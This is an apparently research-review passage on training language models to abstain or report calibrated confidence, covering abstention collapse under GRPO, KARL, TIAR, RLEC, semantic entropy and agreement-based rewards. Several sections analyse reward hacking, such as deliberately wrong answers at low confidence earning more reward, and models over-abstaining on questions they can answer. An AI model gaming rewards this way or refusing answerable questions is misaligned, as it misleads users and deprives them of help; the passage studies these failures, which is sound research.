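Wei and colleagues trained a baseline by imitation to say "I don't know" to factual questions that the original model had failed in every sampled attempt. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, which this training had not covered, the baseline declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right, although the original model could solve 83.0%. It may have been unable to solve some of the problems it declined, because imitating reference answers without any abstentions also reduced the model's score to 16.3%. The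 TruthRL model, trained on the same factual questions, declined only 2.7% of the mathematics problems and got 84.6% right.

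## Why abstention training collapses

Training on the rewards in the previous section can produce a model that declines every question, even though a model that maximised those rewards would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold. A model that declines questions it could answer gets less reward than it could, because training has failed to reach the optimum. This differs from gaming a flawed reward, where a model gets more reward than it would from honest attempts, as with deliberate nonsense under the logarithmic reward.

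Declining every question is sometimes a sensible policy rather than a collapse. Jha and colleagues' small Granite model declined every medical question when its threshold was 65%. It had been right only about half the time when it answered everything, so unless it could tell which answers were more likely to be right, it could do no better than decline them all.

### Groups without a right answer

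Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a question, each with a 5% chance of being right. The chance that none is right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. If each response has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that none is right falls to about 17%. When a group has no right answers but contains both wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a positive advantage as long as the reward for abstaining is higher than the reward for a wrong answer. With six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

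A model should learn to abstain on a question it gets right only 5% of the time. But the same network handles every question, so learning to abstain on hard ones can also make it abstain on easier ones. Right answers then become rare even where the model is competent. If it answers such a question a tenth of the time and is right in 60% of those attempts, 61% of its groups of eight responses contain no right answer. In 43% of all groups, every response is an abstention, so the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that group.

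In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap". They trained Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose quickly while accuracy fell. The effect was worst at a batch size of 64, where the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with answers, the most common kind had no right answer.

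That count doesn't by itself show that the training is biased. With these rewards, the average update on a question favours answering if the model's attempts are right more than half the time, however many groups favour abstaining. The harm comes from abstention spreading to other questions and from lost practice, because a model that stops answering early in training doesn't learn to answer questions it fails at first. The same model could learn some of these, since its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 56.3% with a plain correctness reward.

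### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

In Gao and colleagues' reward, right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. Abstentions earn 1 if the group contains no right answer and −1 if it does. The group thus serves as a running estimate of the model's "knowledge boundary", which can move as the model improves.

The new reward also lowers the threshold for answering. If the other seven responses in a group of eight are all attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance that all seven are wrong exceeds the chance that an eighth attempt would be right, which requires each attempt to have less than about a 20% chance of being right.

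Groups with no right answer still favour abstention, so the new reward doesn't remove the risk of collapse. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain correctness reward. Wrong answers and abstentions both earn 0 under this reward, so a group containing only these has no effect on training. The second stage uses the new reward on every question. The table gives the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions.

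| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Correctness reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL's reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, first stage with correctness reward only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |

The new reward did little better than the fixed rewards when it was used throughout training, so most of the two-stage model's gain came from the first stage. With one point deducted for each error, the two-stage model scored 26.0 per hundred questions, compared with 23.4 for the model trained with fixed rewards. It scored higher on this measure in seven of the eight comparisons Gao and colleagues ran across two models and four datasets. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on NaturalQuestions, where it scored 2.1 and the fixed-reward model scored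 6.8.

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. A correctness reward never favours abstaining, so by the end of the first stage the model no longer abstained at all. The second stage therefore had no abstentions to reward, and the model kept guessing. If a response has a probability of one in a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight samples will not include it, whether it is an answer or "I don't know".

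### Strengthening the push in each group

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the group differently. They keep the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and compute the usual GRPO advantages. To the advantage of each abstention they then add

w × (1 − 2s)

where s is the share of the group's attempts that are right and w is a weight, normally 1. In a group with one right answer, five wrong answers and two abstentions, this raises the advantage of abstaining from 0.71 to 1.37. Putting the adjustment into the reward instead would shift the group's mean and weaken the push towards rare right answers. When they tried this, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the fixed rewards.

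Pan and colleagues argue that fixed rewards treat all questions as equally difficult. But GRPO already favours abstaining on questions where most attempts fail, and their adjustment for difficulty changes sign at the same 50% failure rate. The adjustment therefore strengthens GRPO's existing incentives without moving the threshold. In a group with no correct answers, it adds a full point to the advantage of abstaining, which could worsen the trap that Gao and colleagues describe.

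The measured benefit is small. On AbstentionBench, a collection of tests that include unanswerable questions, the adjusted Llama model had a higher F1 than the one with fixed rewards on 17 of 31 datasets. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions a model declines with the share of its refusals that are warranted. The adjusted model was more accurate on 11 of 24 datasets. Both counts are close to an even split, and each setting had only one training run. On FreshQA, accuracy was 54% with a weight of 0, 37% with 0.3 and 56% with 0.5. These erratic results suggest large differences between runs. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract to have the best F1 in five of six categories, but on the six representative datasets they report, their Llama model came first alone on one and tied for first on another.

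### The collapse law

Many reinforcement learning methods penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that this penalty can fail to prevent a collapse into abstention, even when the original model answered nearly everything.

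Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, v the log-odds of attempting it, and v₀ the log-odds before training. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ, and p is the chance of being right. The slope of the training objective with respect to v is

a(1 − a) × [p − λ(1 − p) − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected payoff from answering, and the last is the penalty's pull back towards the starting model. The factor outside the brackets multiplies both, and it falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model answers less often, both the payoff and the penalty therefore have less effect on its training.

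If the model could adjust v separately for every question, this would only slow training. With a small β, each question would still end up on the correct side of the threshold. Collapse also requires that answering everything loses points on average, and that the questions share a limited internal signal. In the mathematical model, v is a common term plus a bounded measure of how promising the question looks. Losses on hard questions lower the common term, which also lowers v for easy questions.

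Under these conditions and some technical ones, the average training reward starts below zero and climbs towards it, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The reward therefore improves steadily while the model is abstaining more and more. The model can later recover by learning to separate easy questions from hard ones, but by then the updates are so small that the time this takes grows exponentially with the separation needed.

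The KL penalty is also too small to stop a model from declining every question. For a model that starts out answering 88% of questions, the penalty for declining all of them is β × ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1β. With β at 0.01, this is about 0.02 points per question, while answering with 55% accuracy loses an average of 1.475 points per question when each error is penalized 4.5 points. Measuring the divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the trained one, would help, because it grows without limit as the chance of answering approaches zero.

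As described in the previous section, GRPO also cancels the size of the penalty by dividing by the standard deviation. Once answers are so rare that a group holds at most one, a penalty of 4.5 acts like a penalty of 1, even though it should set the threshold at 82%. Che and colleagues prove that discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling replacements leaves the average update per sampled response unchanged, so it doesn't prevent the collapse.

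To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to mark whether it was answering or refusing. They used RLOO, which avoids GRPO's division. On 500 new easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, the median stayed at 1.000. This is good evidence that losing points on hard questions made the model stop answering easy ones.

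A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. The probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, longer than most researchers would wait, before the median recovered to 1.0 and the mean to 0.65.

It is less clear how often ordinary abstention training meets these conditions. TruthRL reduced errors without making its models refuse every question. Che and colleagues suggest that answering everything may not have lost points on TruthRL's training questions. But TruthRL's starting models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the test sets, so this explanation works only if the training questions were easier than the test questions. Another possible reason is the form of the refusal, since Che and colleagues tested a forced choice in the first token and not refusals that a model writes freely.

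The proposed fix is to make the model answer every question in training and report a confidence, and to apply the threshold only afterwards. The reward is the RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues with a larger weight on correctness. At RLCR's weight of 1, a right answer with zero stated confidence gets no more reward than a wrong one, so a model could get stuck giving wrong answers with no confidence. Any weight above 1 avoids this by rewarding the right answer more, even at zero confidence. With a weight of 2, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%. However, the confidence came from a linear probe on the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the fix works for confidence the model writes out.

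### Telling the model its threshold

A user might prefer to put the threshold t in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way on mathematics, drawing t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). On AIME 2024 competition problems, the refusal rate hardly changed with t, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning one strategy from so many thresholds. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every threshold.

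He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, blame the algorithm instead. In their training runs, most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards. When a group has two, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. For example, in a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the threshold t is 0.1 or 0.9. The threshold has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This would also explain the excess refusals at low thresholds, since a small penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one.

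Without the division, the same abstentions get +0.083 at t = 0.1 and +6.75 at t = 0.9. The threshold now affects the updates, but questions with high thresholds dominate them. RLEC, the method He and colleagues propose, therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ, which leaves the best decision unchanged. It raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so the model gets a strong signal early and more stable updates later.

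They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions, half mathematics and half HotpotQA, with thresholds up to 0.9. Their reproduction of Wu and colleagues' method failed as the original had, and doubling the group size to 16 didn't fix it. With RLEC, the average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% at a threshold of 0.1 to 49% at 0.9. Accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested.

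These results are evidence against the idea that a single model can't adapt to different thresholds. Wu and colleagues' account of a noisy training problem may still be partly right, because removing the division was not enough. With b fixed at 1, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. With b fixed at 0, it learned to distinguish them, but its abstention rate swung sharply. RLEC worked by managing the imbalance between thresholds as well as preserving the signal. He and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between schedules mean little.

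They also compared RLEC with RLCR, applying each threshold t to RLCR's stated confidence. They scored a right answer as 1 − t, a wrong one as −t and an abstention as 0, then averaged over thresholds and benchmarks. RLCR scored higher with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 to 0.153), while RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 to 0.146). RLEC offers finer control, because the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

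Neither method helped much with obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, the larger RLEC model's accuracy fell short of the requested threshold by 0.368 on average, compared with 0.372 for a model trained on correctness alone. RLEC scored better because it declined more questions, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable.

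## Agreement among sampled answers as a training label

Most of the training described so far needs a reference answer for every question. An easier way to detect doubt is to sample several answers from the model, because a model that answers the same question differently each time is probably guessing. Researchers measure how much the answers agree, then train a model to state that level of agreement as its confidence or to abstain when agreement is low.

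### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the usual measure, semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it further in *Nature*. The first step is to sample several answers to a question. The next is to group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model usually makes that judgement. The last step is to find each group's share P of the probability and compute

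SE = −Σ P ln P

The original version takes the shares from the model's token probabilities, while a simpler one just counts samples.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If ten samples split 6 to 4, the semantic entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.306 + 0.367 ≈ 0.67 nats

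(A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms.) Ten samples with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0, however much their wording varied, and ten with all different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

The result depends on how the sampled answers are grouped. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post by the Oxford group behind the *Nature* paper, describes two grouping mistakes. In one, the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis, where the difference matters. In the other, it separated answers with a full date from those with only the year, so the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. Shi, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *SAGE*, designed a measure that keeps different numbers, symbols and answer options apart but varies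 smoothly enough to train on.

Semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors, where another random draw would have produced a different answer. It misses errors that the model repeats, a limitation Farquhar noted in a University of Oxford announcement (2024). If all ten samples gave the wrong answer KRAS G12D, the entropy would be zero, the same as for ten right answers. A model can repeat an error when its training data contain a common misconception or when its reasoning fails in the same way every time.

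### Labels from a frozen model

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much compute as a plain answer. Training a model to report its uncertainty directly shifts most of that extra compute from everyday use to training. For instance, in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on a model's hidden states, using semantic entropy as the label.

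Most methods of this kind measure agreement on a fixed model before training starts and then freeze the label, so the model in training can't raise its agreement score by changing its samples. It can if agreement is recomputed during training. For example, a model rewarded simply for agreeing with itself could get a higher reward by repeating one answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

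The simplest frozen label is a decision to answer or abstain. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers from Llama-3-8B to each of 2,000 questions per dataset. If the semantic entropy exceeded a threshold, they set the training target to "I don't know the answer." Otherwise, they used the model's own usual answer, right or wrong. They then trained the model to imitate these targets.

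Tjandra and colleagues tried nine entropy thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25. The lowest labels a question for abstention unless all ten sampled answers agree, because even a 9–1 split has an entropy of 0.33. The highest labels it for abstention only if all ten differ. Making these labels requires no reference answers, but the researchers needed them to choose the threshold, because they picked the one that scored best on 500 graded validation questions.

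Their score is the distance from a model that answers everything correctly:

√((W² + (1 − R)²) / 2)

where W and R are the shares of all questions that the model gets wrong and right. Lower is better. Declining everything scores 0.71, and answering everything with 70% accuracy scores 0.30. The table gives averages for full-sentence and short answers, with scores on the training datasets before the slash and on other datasets after it.

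| Label for abstention | Full sentences | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.380 / 0.425 | 0.467 / 0.525 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by Llama-3-70B | 0.364 / 0.406 | 0.428 / 0.473 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by DeBERTa | 0.411 / 0.432 | 0.427 / 0.482 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 0.521 / 0.541 | 0.438 / 0.485 |
| One answer graded wrong | 0.399 / 0.438 | 0.469 / 0.508 |

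Tjandra and colleagues report reducing hallucination by up to 30.1%. That figure is the drop in this distance from 0.521 for a model trained on exact wordings to 0.364 for theirs. Two full sentences rarely match word for word, so comparing exact wordings makes almost every question look uncertain. Against the original model, the improvement is about 4% for full sentences and 8% for short answers. When DeBERTa, a much smaller model, grouped the answers, training made full-sentence results worse.

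The agreement label also outperformed a label based on whether a single answer was right. This may be partly because Tjandra and colleagues could tune the threshold for semantic entropy but not for a right-or-wrong grade.

### Agreement as stated confidence

In *SaySelf*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the label to teach a model to state its confidence as a number out of 10. They sampled 100 responses from the original model to each of 90,000 HotpotQA questions, grouped them by similarity, and used the reference answer to find a correct group. The training target was a response from that group, with the group's share of the samples, rounded to a number out of 10, as the confidence. If 60 of the 100 responses fell in the correct group, the confidence was 6. The target also included an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which GPT-4 wrote after comparing the groups.

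Because the reference answer determines which group is used, this label is closer to an estimated success rate than to agreement alone. If 90 samples repeat a wrong answer and 10 are right, the model learns to give the right answer with a confidence of 1 out of 10, and the repeated error never gets a high label. But Xu and colleagues trained only on correct answers and dropped questions with no correct sample, so the data contain no examples of what confidence to state after a wrong answer. A model that learned to report how often it would give its current answer would fit the labels perfectly and still state a confidence of 9 for the repeated error.

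A second stage can correct this, because it grades the model's new answers with reinforcement learning. It uses PPO and the reward

1 − 2 × (correctness − confidence)²

The reward no longer depends on agreement, and a model can earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with low confidence than by trying to answer correctly. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of success earns 0.5 on average, while deliberate nonsense at the lowest confidence, 1 out of 10, earns 0.98. RLCR avoids this flaw by adding a separate reward for correctness. Xu and colleagues report that task performance held up, so their model apparently didn't learn to give nonsense answers. The stage took only about an hour, which may not have been long enough for the model to find this strategy.

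The paper also reports lower expected calibration error (ECE), but its formula averages the absolute difference between confidence and correctness for each answer, without bins. Absolute error favours extreme confidence over honest confidence, so lower scores don't necessarily mean better calibration.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, kept the agreement label for reinforcement learning itself. They represented each sampled answer as a vector and built a matrix of the similarities between the vectors. They then computed the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, so they didn't have to decide strictly which answers match. If the samples formed two tight, unrelated clusters of 6 and 4, the eigenvalues would be 0.6 and 0.4 and the entropy 0.67, as before. Partial similarity between the clusters would lower the entropy.

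An entropy of 0.67 isn't a probability, so they fitted an S-shaped curve from entropy to the chance of error, using held-out questions with graded answers. This step, known as Platt scaling, is where reference answers enter. Qwen2.5-7B then received a question with an answer written in advance, reasoned about it, and stated an uncertainty u. Its reward was

1 − max(0.05, |u − target|)

Scoring by absolute difference does less harm here than when the target is a single right-or-wrong grade, because the target is one fixed number for each question. Stating that number, or any number within five points of it, earns the maximum reward. The comparison model used the same set-up but with a Brier reward on the answer's grade.

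| Training | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| None, reasoning first | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Agreement target | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

The agreement target improved calibration but not discrimination. The training algorithm may explain much of the difference in calibration between this target and the Brier reward. Every report in a group concerned the same fixed answer and so shared one outcome. In that situation, GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes Brier-trained reports towards 0 and 1. The agreement target is fixed rather than random, so the division leaves the best report unchanged. A Brier run without the division would have tested this explanation. The ECE of 0.03 on school mathematics is impressive for a model trained on trivia,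 but it comes from a single unfamiliar dataset where the AUROC was 0.67, so it could partly reflect an average confidence that happened to match the success rate.

### Repeated errors and outdated labels

Platt scaling corrects overconfidence only on average. Suppose a model's samples agree completely on 100 questions and it is right on 85 of them. The fitted curve would assign roughly 85% confidence to all 100. That is well calibrated, but the 15 repeated errors get the same label as the right answers. Training on these labels gives the model no incentive to learn what distinguishes the errors from the right answers, whereas a reward based on correctness does.

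Measurements by Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, suggest that sampled answers often repeat the same error. They computed confidence from semantic entropy as exp(−SE), which gives 0.51 for the 6–4 split and never exceeds the largest group's share. Without any supporting paragraphs, the original Qwen2.5-7B got 24% of HotpotQA questions right, with an ECE of 0.31. If it was overconfident throughout, as their plot largely indicates, its average confidence was about 54%, so its samples agreed far more often than they were right.

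Frozen labels also describe the model as it was before training. Gao and colleagues' Llama model became much more accurate on NaturalQuestions with a correctness reward, so labels from the original model would have trained it to express doubt on many questions it later got right. Training can also change how well agreement predicts correctness. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on correctness alone, its accuracy on another version of NaturalQuestions stayed at 45%, but the ECE of its agreement-based confidence rose from 0.12 to 0.17 and its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The same training left Qwen's ECE almost unchanged.

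How much this matters depends on what training changes. Tjandra and colleagues' targets include the model's own answers, so they teach it little new knowledge. Jenane and colleagues train a small set of added weights that one can switch on after the original model has answered, so the label still matches the model that answers. Xu and colleagues' training also changes the answers, but their second stage replaces the old labels with new grades.

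### Making agreement track correctness

Yu and colleagues instead compute the signal during training. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), trains the model so that its sampled answers agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong, without having it state a confidence. For each HotpotQA training question, the model gives eight answers. The agreement reward for a right answer is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the share that disagree. CSR adds this reward, with a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2, to an ordinary correctness reward. Every update therefore uses reference answers, and repeating an answer increases the reward only if the answer is right.

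Suppose three of the eight answers are right, three share one wrong answer, and the other two are wrong in different ways.

| Answer | Agreement reward | Total, weight 0.8 | Total, weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.29 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| Wrong, shared by three | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Wrong, given once | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

A correctness reward alone gives all five wrong answers the same score. CSR gives the shared error the lowest reward, which discourages the repeated mistakes that semantic entropy fails to detect.

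The agreement reward is easy to game when used alone. In the example, a wrong answer that appears in no other sample receives more than three times the reward of a right one. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama on this reward alone, the model's accuracy fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 questions. AUROC, computed on the few questions the model still got right, then swung between 0.84 and 0.99.

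The results were much better with both rewards. The table gives ECE and AUROC averaged over HotpotQA and three unfamiliar datasets. The two methods marked "stated" use the confidence the model writes, and the others use exp(−SE) over 16 samples.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.74 |
| Correctness only | 0.19 / 0.77 | 0.26 / 0.78 | 0.21 / 0.75 |
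| Rewarding Doubt (stated) | 0.20 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.76 | 0.13 / 0.80 |
| RLCR (stated) | 0.16 / 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.18 / 0.68 |
| CSR | 0.11 / 0.83 | 0.11 / 0.87 | 0.13 / 0.80 |

The comparison with the first two rows is the fairest, because the stated-confidence models answered only once and RLCR trained with supporting paragraphs that were missing at test time. For the sampled methods, a question also counted as right in the AUROC only if at least half of its samples were right, which itself requires some agreement. When Yu and colleagues measured agreement in four other ways, CSR did better than the untrained and correctness-only models in 23 of 24 comparisons. The user still has to generate several samples with CSR, but fewer than with the untrained model. On HotpotQA, CSR's AUROC was about 0.90 with eight samples, while the untrained Llama reached only 0.74 with 32.

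Late in training, the rising weight can make the reward favour scattered wrong answers on questions that the model seldom gets right. Once the weight passes 1, a wrong answer that no other sample gives earns more than a unique right answer, which earns 1. At a weight of 1.2, a unique wrong answer also earns more when two of the eight samples are right, since each of those earns 1.17. This incentive may have contributed to the loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, where Llama got 27% right with CSR and 31% with correctness alone, though the gap was only about a point for the other two models. Raising the weight above 1 barely improved calibration. In a run with Qwen that held it at 1, where unique right and wrong answers earn the same, ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.115 for the rising schedule.

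## Agreement as a reward, and how errors become consistent

Some methods drop frozen labels and reward a model's samples for agreeing during training, whether the samples are right or wrong.

In the sotorasib example, ten samples split 6 to 4 between two answers. Suppose the six are wrong, and each sample's reward is the share of samples that give the same answer. The wrong samples get 0.6 and the right ones get 0.4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +0.82 and −1.22, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. If this continues until all ten samples are wrong, they all get a reward of 1 and the question has no further effect on training. Semantic entropy has then fallen from 0.67 to 0, so it no longer helps detect the error.

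### Four rewards that need no reference answers

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this share as the reward in its method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). EMPO groups answers by meaning, using fixed rules for mathematics and a small language model for other subjects.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method by Zuo and colleagues, takes a majority vote and gives a reward of 1 to every sample with the most common answer and 0 to the others. When there are two different answers, GRPO computes the same advantages from this reward as from EMPO's, because it rescales any two values in the same way. With three or more answers, the advantages differ. If ten samples split 5–3–2, TTRL gives both minority answers an advantage of −1, while EMPO gives −0.64 to the answer with three samples and −1.44 to the answer with two.

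Two other rewards are computed from the tokens of each response separately, so they also work for long texts with no final answer to match. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RENT, which rewards low token entropy. The reward is minus the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the response. Its maximum is 0, which means the model is certain of every token it writes.

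Intuitor, a method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewards self-certainty. This is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's own. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, its value at one step is

−(1/V) Σ ln(V pⱼ)

Self-certainty keeps rising as unlikely tokens become less likely, whereas entropy levels off near zero. With a vocabulary of four tokens, raising the top probability from 97% to 99.7%, with the rest split equally among the other three, improves the entropy reward by 0.14 and self-certainty by 1.72.

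Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch*, under simplifying assumptions, that training on token entropy, self-certainty or the average log-probability of a response makes a model's outputs less random. These token rewards should therefore also tend to make repeated samples more alike.

### Why accuracy rises at first

Concentrating on the most common answer raises accuracy when that answer is usually right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions of two kinds.

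| | 70 easier questions | 30 harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 80% | 20% |
| Probability of wrong answers | one at 20% | one at 50%, three at 10% |
| Semantic entropy before training | 0.50 | 1.36 |
| Semantic entropy after full agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy after full agreement | 100% | 0% |

Overall accuracy rises from 62% to 70%, but on the harder questions the chance that at least one of ten samples is correct falls from 89% to zero. Semantic entropy, which separated the two kinds of question perfectly before training, can't separate them at all afterwards.

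For rewarding agreement to improve the model on a given question, the right answer must be more probable than any single wrong answer, but it doesn't need a majority. An answer with a probability of 30% still wins if the remaining 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong ones. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this for majority voting, in which training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, so a most likely answer that is wrong becomes locked in. With few samples, a close vote can go to either answer by chance.

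The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is far too weak to stop this. For a fixed majority answer and a reward of 1, the optimal policy multiplies that answer's original odds by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty's coefficient. Most of the experiments below used a β of 0.005 or less, which allows a factor of at least e²⁰⁰. EMPO has no such penalty.

### How large the gains were

The reported gains are large, and some match those from training on reference answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

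| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After | With reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | five mathematics sets | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| EMPO | Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| Majority vote | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 63.6 | 63.6 |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
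| Self-certainty | OLMo-2-7B | MATH | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

In the first row, EMPO's lead over training with reference answers comes from three problems on a 40-problem competition set. Without that set, the two models are level. Still, it is striking that a model can do this well without seeing a reference answer.

Part of the gain comes from better formatting, because the models in the EMPO experiments often failed to follow the test's format before training. Showing Qwen2.5-7B five worked examples, with no training, raised its MMLU-Pro score to 46.8%, most of the way to the 50.1% it reached with EMPO. The 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with the five examples than with EMPO (35.3% versus 34.1%).

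Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this by training models with a reward for correct formatting alone. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with the format reward and 57.7% with RENT. Their own runs of majority voting and self-certainty reached 55.9% and 55.5%. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from one competition with 30 problems.

In the RENT experiments, models trained on the test questions, without the answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, RENT beat the format reward by ten points for Mistral-7B, but for the other five models the two scores were within about a point. This is weak evidence that training for low entropy helps on new questions. The Intuitor results are better evidence of transfer. After Intuitor training on mathematics alone, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench's programming problems,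 while the model trained with reference answers scored 8.5%.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) notes in its review of this work that contamination is another possible source of gains. If the test problems were in a model's original training data, almost any reward might lead it to produce the answers. The OLMo-2 result is some evidence against this explanation, because that model's training data are public and its gain is still almost as large as the gain from reference answers.

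### Short-lived improvement

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tracked several models through longer training with token entropy, self-certainty and average log-probability as rewards. Scores usually rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below where they started. To show what changed, they counted Qwen2.5-3B's answers on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong |
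|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 235 |

In the first 20 steps, the model learned to put its right answers where the grader looked for them. It solved no more problems than before. By step 40 it had lost 30 right answers, and its graded score was back where it began. (The paper's text puts the right answers at step 40 at 235, but that is the number of wrong ones.)

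The researchers blame a decline in words such as "but" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in reasoning. These words did become rarer, but in Qwen2.5-3B most of the decline came in the first 20 steps, while the score was still rising, so the decline can't be the whole explanation.

They also found little benefit for instruction-tuned models. To find out why, they blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart in different proportions. Only blends with high initial entropy improved. But instruction tuning also teaches formatting, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of entropy from that of having more formatting mistakes to fix. Zhao and colleagues did see gains from self-certainty in tuned models, including a rise from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH for Llama-3.2-3B.

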